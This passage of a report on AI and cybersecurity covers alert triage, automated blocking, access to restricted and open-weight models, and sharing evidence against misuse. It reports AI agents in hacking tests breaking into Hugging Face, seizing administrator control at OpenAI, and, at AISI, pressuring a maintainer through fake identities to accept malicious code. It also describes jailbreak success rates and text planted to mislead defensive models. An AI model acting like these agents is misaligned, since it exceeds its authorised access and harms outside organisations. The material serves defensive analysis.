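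Harmless actions can also look hostile. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) points out that a large transfer out of the network may be theft on one machine and a scheduled backup on another. A program that regularly contacts an outside server may be under an attacker's control or checking for updates. The product therefore needs a baseline of normal activity for each machine, which is harder to establish in a hospital with specialised equipment than in an office with similar laptops.

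AI makes it easier to produce malicious programs that match no existing signature. *BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents got past the security product in 71 of 90 runs across six endpoint products. That count includes any runs in which the product raised an alert but did not stop the program, so CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers could still be right that endpoint detection can track attackers who use AI agents. But such alerts help only organisations that have someone to read them.

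### AISI's test on its own cloud platform

Most of AISI's cyber ranges had no defenders, so they provide little evidence about detection. AISI's engineers got some direct evidence when they used AI models to look for configuration mistakes in a copy of their own research platform. The copy ran on Amazon's cloud with the same detection systems as the real platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an autonomous agent that started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that was meant to be off-limits to researchers. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed that route.

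A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity. A more advanced system, which scans the cloud environment and has a small sensor on each machine, flagged some of it, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to obtain credentials.

The test is limited evidence about security products in general. AISI was looking for configuration mistakes, not comparing detection systems, and it does not report what share of the agent's actions the better system caught. The alerts came from the agent's more aggressive behaviour, which a patient attacker might avoid. But the test shows that an organisation can pay for an alerting system, see no alerts and wrongly conclude that there has been no attack.

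Other organisations could use the same kind of exercise to check their alarms. AISI spent less than £1,000 on AI models over two weeks. The time of experienced engineers cost more, and a small hospital may not have such engineers.

### How Hugging Face found the intruder

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for material that would help them complete a hacking test. The attack ran from OpenAI's systems into Hugging Face's, so both companies' security teams had a chance to notice it.

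Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with detecting the intrusion. The company uses language models to sort warnings from its monitoring tools, and the connection between several warnings revealed the attack. But by then the agents already had extensive access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they first extracted data, including credentials, from Hugging Face's production servers on Saturday 11 July, before running any code there. Less than 13 hours after they first ran code on one server, they had administrator access across several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together.

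noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises a longer account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team cut off the agents' network access. They had been active in Hugging Face's production systems for about two days.

Several of Hugging Face's tools produced warnings during the attack, but the alerting system did not give them a high enough priority. This fits the company's account of how it found the intrusion if the warnings were connected only late in the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend staffing may have added to the delay.

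The agents were also harder to notice because they sent instructions and stolen data through well-known public services. noze observes that such traffic does not trigger alarms based on a website's reputation.

AI was more clearly useful after the alarm. Hugging Face used AI agents to work out what had happened in hours instead of the usual days. The attack records covered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, including some from before the attacking agents reached Hugging Face. The busiest day had 7,677 actions, or about five a minute. Hugging Face's agents also helped decode data that the intruders had scrambled. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, such as passwords and access keys. If the company had stopped there, it might have left many of the others in use.

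Safeguards on the first commercial models that Hugging Face tried blocked this work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the attack data and any credentials in it inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one.

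### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had received several warnings about its agents before it connected them with the Hugging Face attack.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects an agent scanning the internal network | Staff trace it to a hacking test and decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of an internal server that supplies software to the agents | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control, take the server offline and fix several weaknesses; tests resume on 7 July |
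| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detects unusual account activity | OpenAI stops the tests and finds the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

OpenAI received the alert that led to a full response 11 days after the agents reached the public internet on 8 July. A separate attack by the agents on OpenAI's own systems triggered that alert. OpenAI connected the two attacks when it found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials.

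Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The monitoring tools had worked on 27 June and 5 July, but the staff who investigated did not recognise how serious the activity was. One likely reason is that they expected to see hacking activity during a hacking test. Hospital staff could make a similar mistake by assuming that strange traffic came from a supplier's remote maintenance.

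Containment also took longer than stopping the tests. Early on 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and it disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used to exchange messages. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using the family of research models mainly responsible, but it found another version still running on 29 July.

### The incident at AISI

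Less than two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, agents in one of AISI's tests also took harmful action against outsiders. AISI had given them internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

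This activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team began reviewing the agent's actions within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had stopped all the test runs and isolated the machines. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

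The alarm depended partly on luck. Tor traffic is unusual enough to attract attention, but AISI might not have noticed an agent that used only ordinary websites. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, and it is now adding some. Meanwhile, the project's maintainer had refused the malicious code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

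AISI's response shows that a prepared team can stop an AI agent quickly once it knows there is a problem. But AISI controlled the machines the agents were running on and could switch them off. A bank under attack can only cut the agent off from the bank's own systems, and it has to find every stolen password and hidden route back in.

OpenAI, Hugging Face and AISI are unusually capable defenders because they employ people who understand AI agents, yet the agents were active for two days or more in each case. Agents would probably stay active longer at a small utility.

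Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, has matched each stage of the Hugging Face attack to detection rules that its customers can already switch on. Elastic did this after the attack, so it doesn't show that the rules would have led anyone to stop the attack in time. Hugging Face already had warnings from several tools, but it needed to recognise sooner which ones mattered.

### Why real alerts get lost

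Serious warnings are hard to pick out because hostile events are rare. Suppose an organisation's computers record a million events a day, such as logins and network connections, and ten of these are hostile. A security product detects 90% of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

Real alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9

False alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real, even though the product is right about 99.9% of harmless events. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the day's alerts take 168 hours, which is the work of 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Most hospitals and utilities have far fewer security staff than that, so they have to ignore most alerts or check them very quickly.

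Catching all ten hostile events instead of nine would add one real alert but leave the 1,000 false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would reduce the false alerts to about 100, but a product that flags fewer events may also miss more attacks.

### What AI triage can change

An AI model can do much of the checking. It can look up what else happened on the machine, compare this with normal activity, and dismiss alerts that have a harmless explanation. If it removed 99% of the false alerts and kept 95% of the real ones, about nine real alerts and ten false ones would remain, which one person could check in about three hours.

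| | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI triage | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| AI removes 90% of false alerts | about 9 | about 100 | 8% | 18 hours |
| AI removes 99% of false alerts | about 9 | about 10 | 46% | 3 hours |

These rates are illustrative, and the table shows how much the workload depends on them. A model that removes 90% of false alerts leaves six times as much work as one that removes 99%. A hospital considering such a product should therefore test it on the hospital's own alerts, since the supplier's figures may come from a network with quite different traffic.

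In this example, AI triage also wrongly dismisses 5% of the nine real alerts a day, or about one every two days. These errors matter less if an intrusion sets off several alerts. Each hostile event has a 14.5% chance of escaping both the product and the triage (1 − 0.9 × 0.95), so if the chances were independent, three events would all escape only about 0.3% of the time. In practice the chances are often related. For example, a product that misses one use of a stolen password will probably miss the next one too.

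Looking for connections between alerts can help more than judging each one separately. If the 1,000 false alerts fell at random across 10,000 machines, on average only one or two machines would get three or more in a day. A machine on which an intruder caused three alerts would then be one of only a few to check. Real false alarms are less random, because one badly configured program can set off dozens, so there would be more machines to check. An intruder can also spread the work over many machines. The Hugging Face attackers acted from a large number of short-lived environments, which makes it harder to see that their actions belong to one attack.

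Hugging Face's experience suggests that AI can make such connections, but this is one company's account of one attack, and the AI made the connection only after the agents had gained extensive access. AISI's cloud exercise also gives reason for caution, because models reviewing the platform's source code overrated the severity of many problems, and experienced engineers had to find the important ones. Sorting alerts is a different task, but it requires similar knowledge of what is normal and what the organisation has already dealt with.

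Attackers can also try to mislead the AI models that defenders use. Barbieri and colleagues warn that attackers can influence the records a defensive model reads, and may be able to plant text in them that steers it towards the wrong conclusion. Attackers can create distractions too, and Hugging Face had to separate decoy activity from the real damage as part of its investigation.

### Responding without waiting for a person

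Security software can also respond to an alert automatically by blocking a connection, disabling an account or isolating a machine. The main advantage is speed. If an alert arrives at a small utility at 8 p.m. on Friday and nobody reads it until 8 a.m. on Monday, the attacker has had 60 hours. The agents at Hugging Face needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator access across several clusters, and the fastest run on AISI's Zero Energy range took just over five hours.

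Barbieri and colleagues tested automated response on a small simulated company network. When a sensor raised an alarm, an AI agent examined the network's records and decided whether to request a block. The agent could not change the network directly. Separate software checked that its request was in the required form and that the action was on an approved list. These checks limit the damage a mistaken or manipulated agent can do.

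The system contained the attack in 13 of 18 trials, making its first block 26 to 76 seconds after the AI received its instructions. In the other five, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files. In four of these trials the AI failed to return its decision in the required format, and in the fifth it did not confirm an attack. The newest of the three models, GPT-5.2, contained the attack in all six of its trials, so newer models may do better.

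These times start after the sensor has raised an alarm, so they leave out the stage that caused much of the delay in July. All 18 trials used the same attack scenario. Most importantly for a hospital, the researchers ran no trials without an attack, so they could not measure how often the system would block harmless activity.

Blocking legitimate activity by mistake can do serious damage. If the software isolates the server that manages a hospital's infusion pumps, nurses may have to set each pump by hand. If it cuts the connection between a water plant's control room and its pumps, operators may be unable to monitor the pressure in the system. In the earlier example, ten false alerts a day remain after good AI triage. If the software isolated a machine for every alert and one false alert in 50 involved an essential machine, it would wrongly cut off an essential machine every five days on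 average.

Whether automatic blocking is worthwhile depends on how much damage it prevents and how much harm a mistake does. If every real alert leads to a block that prevents damage L, and every false alert leads to a block that causes harm C, blocking is worthwhile when:

L > C × (false alerts ÷ real alerts)

L has to be about 111 times as large as C without triage, but only about 1.2 times as large with triage that removes 99% of false alerts. An office laptop easily meets the lower threshold, because one employee loses a few hours' work if a block is wrong, while an intruder on the laptop might reach the whole network. The pump server is a harder case because both a successful attack and a wrong block could harm patients.

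A narrower block can reduce the harm. The hospital could let the software cut the pump server off from the internet and the office network but not from the pumps. The AI made a similarly narrow block in one of Barbieri and colleagues' trials, where harmless monitoring data and the attacker's traffic were going to the same address. It blocked only the attacker's channel. Blocking the whole address would have stopped the monitoring too.

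Hospitals would also want blocks that expire after a set time, exceptions for essential equipment, and approval from a second person before the software cuts off a shared system. Barbieri and colleagues' system does not yet support these. Without these limits, an attacker might be able to make an essential machine look hostile so that the hospital's own software blocks it.

Deciding whether to allow automatic blocking is hardest for a utility with nobody on duty at night. It may be the only response the utility can make before morning, but nobody will be there to reverse a mistake. The utility could let the software cut off office computers and remote access, which most plants can do without overnight, and leave decisions about the pump controllers to a person. To set this up safely, it has to know which machines its pumps depend on and test the block while staff are there to restore the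 connection.

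## Should the strongest models be restricted or widely available?

A hospital or bank that wants AI to test its systems or investigate an attack needs a capable model that won't refuse the work. As long as a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer decides who may use it and for what. Anthropic and OpenAI give their least restricted versions only to vetted customers. Critics object that this shuts out most defenders who need help, while attackers turn to models nobody can restrict.

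### The case for restriction

Customers can use a hosted model only through a company's service, so its developer can check who they are, monitor what they do and cut them off. If someone finds a way round the safeguards, the developer can fix the problem for every user at once. The developer loses these powers when it publishes the model's weights, the parameters needed to run it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore calls the misuse risk from publishing a highly cyber-capable model "persistent and irreversible".

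Restriction also gives defenders time. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), argues that limiting Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start before attackers had similar models. Mosk found that firms with early access published about twice as many flaws as expected, which supports part of this claim.

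The delay probably matters most for attackers with little skill. An intelligence service can employ people who write exploits without AI, but few criminals can. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that AI had enabled everything done by the attacker behind the first South Korean bank breaches.

### The case for wide access

The security researcher Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that the effect of a new ability depends on who adopts it and how fast. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before releasing it. Attackers can already download capable models and strip out their safety training, and Saxe doubts that they will rely much on hosted models, where dedicated teams watch for them. On this view, restriction mainly takes tools away from defenders. Saxe wants developers to offer strong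 hosted models widely, "with monitoring, abuse detection, and rapid response", and American companies to publish more model weights.

The defenders with the least access often have the fewest alternatives. Glasswing began with large technology companies, and most hospitals and water utilities have never been part of it. An independent researcher may have no employer to vouch for them, and a foreign company may need another government's approval.

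Models can refuse defensive work even for paying customers. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng writes that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused his team's security requests, including one to scan OpenWorker for weaknesses. Hugging Face had the same problem during a real attack and used an open-weight model instead.

Saxe's argument has weak points. Some attackers do use monitored models. The Chinese state-sponsored group of 2025 ran its campaign through Claude Code, and Anthropic stopped the campaign only after the group had got into several organisations. Defenders' greater numbers help only if they have time to act on what they find, and many open-source maintainers and hospital IT staff do not. Saxe also points out that attackers have had AI tools for deceiving people for a few years without transforming their operations. But criminals could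 already write convincing emails, and very few could write a browser exploit, so AI that writes exploits could change their operations more.

Both camps include companies with money at stake. A source close to the Trump administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. A ban would remove those companies' cheapest competitors. Companies that publish their models' weights gain customers by doing so, so their assurances about safety deserve as much caution as the calls for a ban.

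### How safeguards on hosted models work

Developers combine several safeguards, because each catches things that the others miss. AISI explains which of them depend on controlling access to the model:

| Safeguard | What it does | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Remains in the model, but users can often remove it easily |
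| Classifiers | Separate programs check requests and answers, and block some of them | Work only on services whose operators choose to run them |
| Monitoring | Looks for misuse across many requests, since a single step may seem harmless | Cannot reach private copies |
| Identity checks | Tie an account to a real person or organisation | Do not apply to people who run their own copy |
| Bans | Cut off a user who breaks the rules | Have no effect on someone who already has a copy |

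Security requests are especially hard to classify because a program's owner and a criminal may ask for exactly the same thing. Suppose an AI developer receives 10,000 security requests, of which 50 are malicious. A classifier that blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 5% of the legitimate ones would stop 45 malicious requests and about 500 legitimate ones, or about 11 legitimate requests for every malicious one.

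Identity checks can reduce the number of legitimate requests that are wrongly blocked. If verified customers send 8,000 of the legitimate requests and the developer exempts them from blocking, the classifier wrongly blocks only about 100 requests and still stops the same 45 malicious requests. These numbers are illustrative, but developers set up trusted access programmes to get this kind of improvement. The drawbacks are that users who cannot get verified are still refused at the original rate, and attackers have a reason to steal verified accounts.

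Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to try to get past models' safeguards. They succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time on GLM-5.3, the open-weight model from Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, and a more ingenious technique might still work. In June 2026, somebody reportedly found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's strongest models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

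Developers have less control over a model once people can download it. Anthropic brought Fable back on 1 July with tighter safeguards that applied to every customer. Z.ai can improve the safeguards in its next model, but it cannot recall the copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have.

Some open-weight models rarely refuse to help with attacks to begin with. GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model, refused none of the attack tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

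### Who can use the strongest models now

Models at least as capable as Mythos Preview have been available to the public for months. Fable 5 came out in June, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is public too. Both run on their developers' servers with safeguards that block some security work. Anthropic and OpenAI still reserve some access for vetted customers, who mostly get the same ability with fewer blocks, along with a few specialised models.

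OpenAI's trusted access programme, Daybreak, has two parts. Daybreak Blue gives organisations models for finding and patching flaws, while Daybreak Red offers more advanced or unreleased models for penetration testing. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of Red customers. According to Johnson, OpenAI added identity and account security requirements for this model, along with more frequent checks with OpenAI when a user asks for something high-risk.

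OpenAI also monitors whether the model itself breaks the rules. Part of GPT-6 Cyber's training imitated the Hugging Face incident to teach the model to stay within the systems it has permission to access. For a hospital that lets an agent test its network, this restraint matters as much as skill, because an agent that moves from the test machine to the pump server could interrupt care.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program makes a similar distinction with its three tiers. A hospital in the lowest tier that wants someone to attack its network as a test would usually hire a security firm with broader access.

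Monitoring also creates conflict with customers. In late October, OpenAI began telling Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models", including safeguards against misuse, even if they had set their accounts not to share it. Researchers feared that OpenAI would train models on their methods and then compete with them. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and it would use the data only to prevent abuse.

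Matin's answer addresses training but not the risk of storing sessions. A researcher's session may contain a zero-day that the software's maker has not yet fixed, so an AI developer that keeps sessions to look for abuse also collects unpatched flaws. An intruder who gained access to the stored sessions would learn about those flaws before most defenders did. But without any monitoring, the developer would have no way to notice a customer who lied about being a defender.

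### How AISI measures the open-weight lag

How much time restriction buys depends largely on how soon an open-weight model can do the same things. AISI estimated this in July 2026 by testing open-weight models and looking for the closed model (one with private weights) that had performed about as well:

Lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the closed model it matches

AISI tested individual skills by giving each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It tested whole intrusions by running each model ten times on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run. The table also includes later results from other tests. The last lag is the difference between the dates AISI gives.

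| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI's 70 tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's 70 tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Epoch AI's cyber index | leading closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
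| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Three new AISI ranges | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | about 4 months |

AISI concluded from its July results that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

The estimate of 4 to 7 months understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro lags behind the leading models. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not the leading model even then, so its lag on that test was more than seven months. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks, because it has few ranges and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long job.

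Open-weight models also cost less to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run, though extra attempts help little if the model never finishes the task. A fairer comparison uses only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On those tasks, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro.

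### Why the lag may not predict the next jump

The lag measures how long ago closed models reached the level open-weight models have now, so it cannot show how long open-weight models will take to match today's closed models. When AISI published its estimate, GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances AISI had seen. No open-weight model AISI had tested had yet matched those two.

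Suppose closed models score 50 on a test in February and 80 in April, and an open-weight model scores 50 in June. The lag is four months. If no open-weight model reaches 80 until the following February, the lag has grown to ten months, which could not have been predicted from the June figure.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was an early sign that the jump might be hard to match. AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it in July, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but never gained full control on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished once in ten runs, while the best closed models averaged 28.5 steps and finished six or seven times. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

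The Decoder suggested that distillation (training one model on another's answers) might explain the gap in exploit writing. If closed models refuse to write exploits, a model that learns from their answers will see few examples. According to Lawfare, however, Dean Ball of OpenAI said on X that distillation could not explain away Kimi K3's performance. Epoch AI's figures loosely fit The Decoder's suggestion. Open-weight models were on average four months behind on Epoch AI's index of general ability, but Barry calculated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on the cyber index.

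Three months later, the gap had largely returned to its size before the jump. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, with its weights due by 4 November. AISI found that it matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges. On one of these, Doing Life, Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and Mythos 5 in 2, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Doing Life is harder than The Last Ones in some respects, such as having real-time antivirus on every machine. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the cost of a successful run at about $42. If failed runs cost as much, an attacker would spend about $140 for each success.

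Moonshot reached this level without building a new model from scratch. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training. Anyone with a model's published weights and enough money can in principle train it further, so a test on release day may understate what people will eventually do with the model.

Different tests can also give different lags for the same model. According to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built 50 exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That would put it only about four months behind. Barry's estimate of six to seven months places it at a level closed models reached before Mythos Preview existed. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according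 to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 seems to have caught up sooner in writing exploits than in carrying out whole intrusions.

Closed models have meanwhile jumped ahead again. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, in every completed run, while neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 solved it. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra by 1 September, so if open-weight models lag by four to seven months, an equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027. Open-weight developers roughly kept to that schedule after the last jump, but a single case is weak evidence that they will do so again.

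### What a hospital gains from four to seven months

Even a reliable lag protects an operator only if fixes arrive within it. Suppose defenders get a closed model four months, or 122 days, before attackers get an equivalent one, and use the model to find a flaw in a component of a hospital's records system. The component's maker takes 90 days to release a fix, and the hospital has it in place 26 days later, as in the earlier example of a supplier's patch. If the defenders report the flaw on the first day, the hospital is protected from it on day 116. Any flaw they report after day 6 is still unpatched at the hospital when attackers get their model.

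A seven-month head start moves that cut-off from day 6 to day 97. Faster repair helps almost as much. If the maker needs 30 days for a repair, the cut-off is day 66 with a four-month head start and day 157 with a seven-month one. No measured lag is long enough for a device that takes a year to update.

The case for restriction is therefore strongest for software that companies can fix and distribute quickly, such as browsers and cloud services. It is weakest for medical and industrial equipment, whose owners need the extra months for other work, such as isolating machines and finding neglected systems. They can start that work without a restricted model, though a capable model that did not refuse their requests would help.

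The time can also be shorter than calculated, because the calculation assumes that attackers cannot get useful work out of the hosted closed model before an open-weight equivalent arrives. Once Fable 5 and GPT-6.2 Astra became publicly available, this assumption depended on their safeguards.

### Open-weight models in real attacks

If open-weight models give criminals a dangerous new ability, attacks that use it should eventually appear. On 6 October 2026 Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has defended open models, wrote that more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. According to Blanco, Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning such models.

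The next day CrowdStrike published its account of the South Korean bank breaches, in which the attacker used GLM-5.3 in some sessions but relied mainly on a DeepSeek model. The case is better evidence that attackers combine whatever models they can get than that any one release was decisive. But it weakens the argument that a lack of reported misuse shows a model isn't being misused, because investigators can take weeks to learn which model an attacker used and often never find out.

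By the end of the month Lambert was less sure. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) was prompted by "Black October", a nickname for a run of critical flaw disclosures that included PHP2Shell and one in GitLab, a software development platform. Lambert took these as the moment AI's cyber risks began to materialise. However, disclosures are not attacks, and Lambert also read reports of overstretched incident responders as a sign that people were working to patch the internet.

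Some developers have tried to find a compromise between keeping weights private and publishing them immediately. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the time to test the model with vetted security partners. Two weeks is long enough to fix a few urgent flaws in a cloud service, but it is only about a third of the 43 days that organisations typically take to install a patch.

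Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes that developers decide in stages how openly to release a model. The company, which publishes open-weight models itself, would ask whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, then choose the most open option the evidence supports. It is also studying whether developers can remove dangerous abilities while keeping a model's general intelligence. This looks hard for hacking, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as repairing one.

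A staged approach works only if competitors follow it. If one company waits six months and another publishes an equally capable model after two weeks, attackers will use the second. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once the weights are out, but argues that export controls can still help at the right points. One possible point is access to computing power. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 320 gigabytes of memory for GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters, and 2.8 terabytes for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. Many attackers would have to rent machines that large, and the rental companies could check their customers, although a state with its own data centres would avoid this check.

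### Dependence on decisions in Washington and Beijing

For defenders outside the United States, access also depends on a foreign government. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the US. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Fable returned to international users on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

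Woodward and Rogoyski, who describe these events, report that companies that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, usually with no contractual remedy. The US government had published no criteria for its decision and at first made no exceptions for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. A hospital that used one of these models to sort its security alerts would have immediately lost that help, even though the order was unrelated to anything the hospital had done.

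Woodward and Rogoyski add that other leading American developers have since reportedly accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems. Supporters of restriction can see this as proof that a dangerous model can be withdrawn within hours, but the possibility of withdrawal also makes it risky for an ally to rely on one.

Few countries could build a replacement. The US and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and the cost of training a leading model has risen by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Woodward and Rogoyski instead recommend that governments combine measures such as negotiating guaranteed access, pooling resources with neighbours and running models on computers inside their own borders. Governments could also keep open-weight models as a reserve, because no government can switch off a copy that an organisation already holds.

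That reserve has limits too. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing the next ones. Existing copies would keep working but would fall behind attackers' newer tools. AsiaOne also reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in Irregular's tests, so a copy of it needs careful supervision.

Woodward and Rogoyski think losing access is mostly a future danger, because basic security failings still account for most successful break-ins. A water company that isolates its pumps and replaces default passwords keeps that protection whatever the US or Chinese government decides about access to AI models. Losing access would do more harm to a security team that relies on AI to investigate attacks, which is another reason to follow Hugging Face's advice and have an open-weight model ready.

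## How AI developers and security firms can cooperate against misuse

The South Korean bank breaches of autumn 2026 left evidence with AI companies, banks and a security firm, but none of them saw the whole attack as it happened. If they had quickly combined their evidence, they might have prevented some of the later break-ins. AI developers and security firms can also work together to fix flaws and test defences before attackers get an equally capable model.

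### What each party could see

The attacker ran the hacking tool ARTEX mainly on a DeepSeek model. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached that model through a reseller, a business that buys access to AI models and sells it on. A reseller's customers normally share its account with the AI company, so DeepSeek could have received hostile requests without knowing who sent them.

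The entries for AI companies in this table follow from how such services usually work, not from statements by the companies.

| Party | What it could see | What it probably missed |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller | The customer's account, payments and requests to DeepSeek | Sessions with other models |
| DeepSeek | Requests from the reseller's account | Which customer sent them |
| Hosts of GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 | Requests in the sessions that used those models | The rest of the attacker's work |
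| Anthropic | Requests to Claude itself, such as the one about selling stolen data | Claude Code sessions that ran on other companies' models |
| Each bank | Connections to its own systems | Attacks on other banks |
| CrowdStrike | Settings, instructions and session records on the attacker's servers | Anything the attacker kept elsewhere |

CrowdStrike saw so much only because the attacker had left folders open to anyone. Coker reports that the firm's researchers linked all the attacks to one internet address, where they found a document that led them to a second server with more records. They could not count on an intelligence service to be so careless.

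If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no AI company sees the requests. But attackers do not always run the models themselves. DeepSeek publishes the weights of many of its models, yet this attacker apparently bought access to one, which is easier than finding a machine large enough to run it. Companies that host open-weight models can therefore see some of the misuse if they look for it.

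### What a sharing scheme has to carry

Internet addresses are the easiest evidence to use. A bank that receives the address of an attacking server can search its logs for that address and block it within minutes. But addresses go out of date quickly. Attackers can also use other addresses to hide their traces, as the one in South Korea did, and innocent people may use the same addresses.

Account and payment details stay useful for longer, because an attacker needs a new card or phone number to open a new account. If one AI company bans an attacker, another could check whether the same person is among its customers. The companies can compare coded fingerprints of these details instead of exchanging the details themselves, so that each learns only about people it already serves. The fingerprints have to be made with a secret key, because otherwise anyone who obtained one could work out the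 phone number behind it by trying every possible number.

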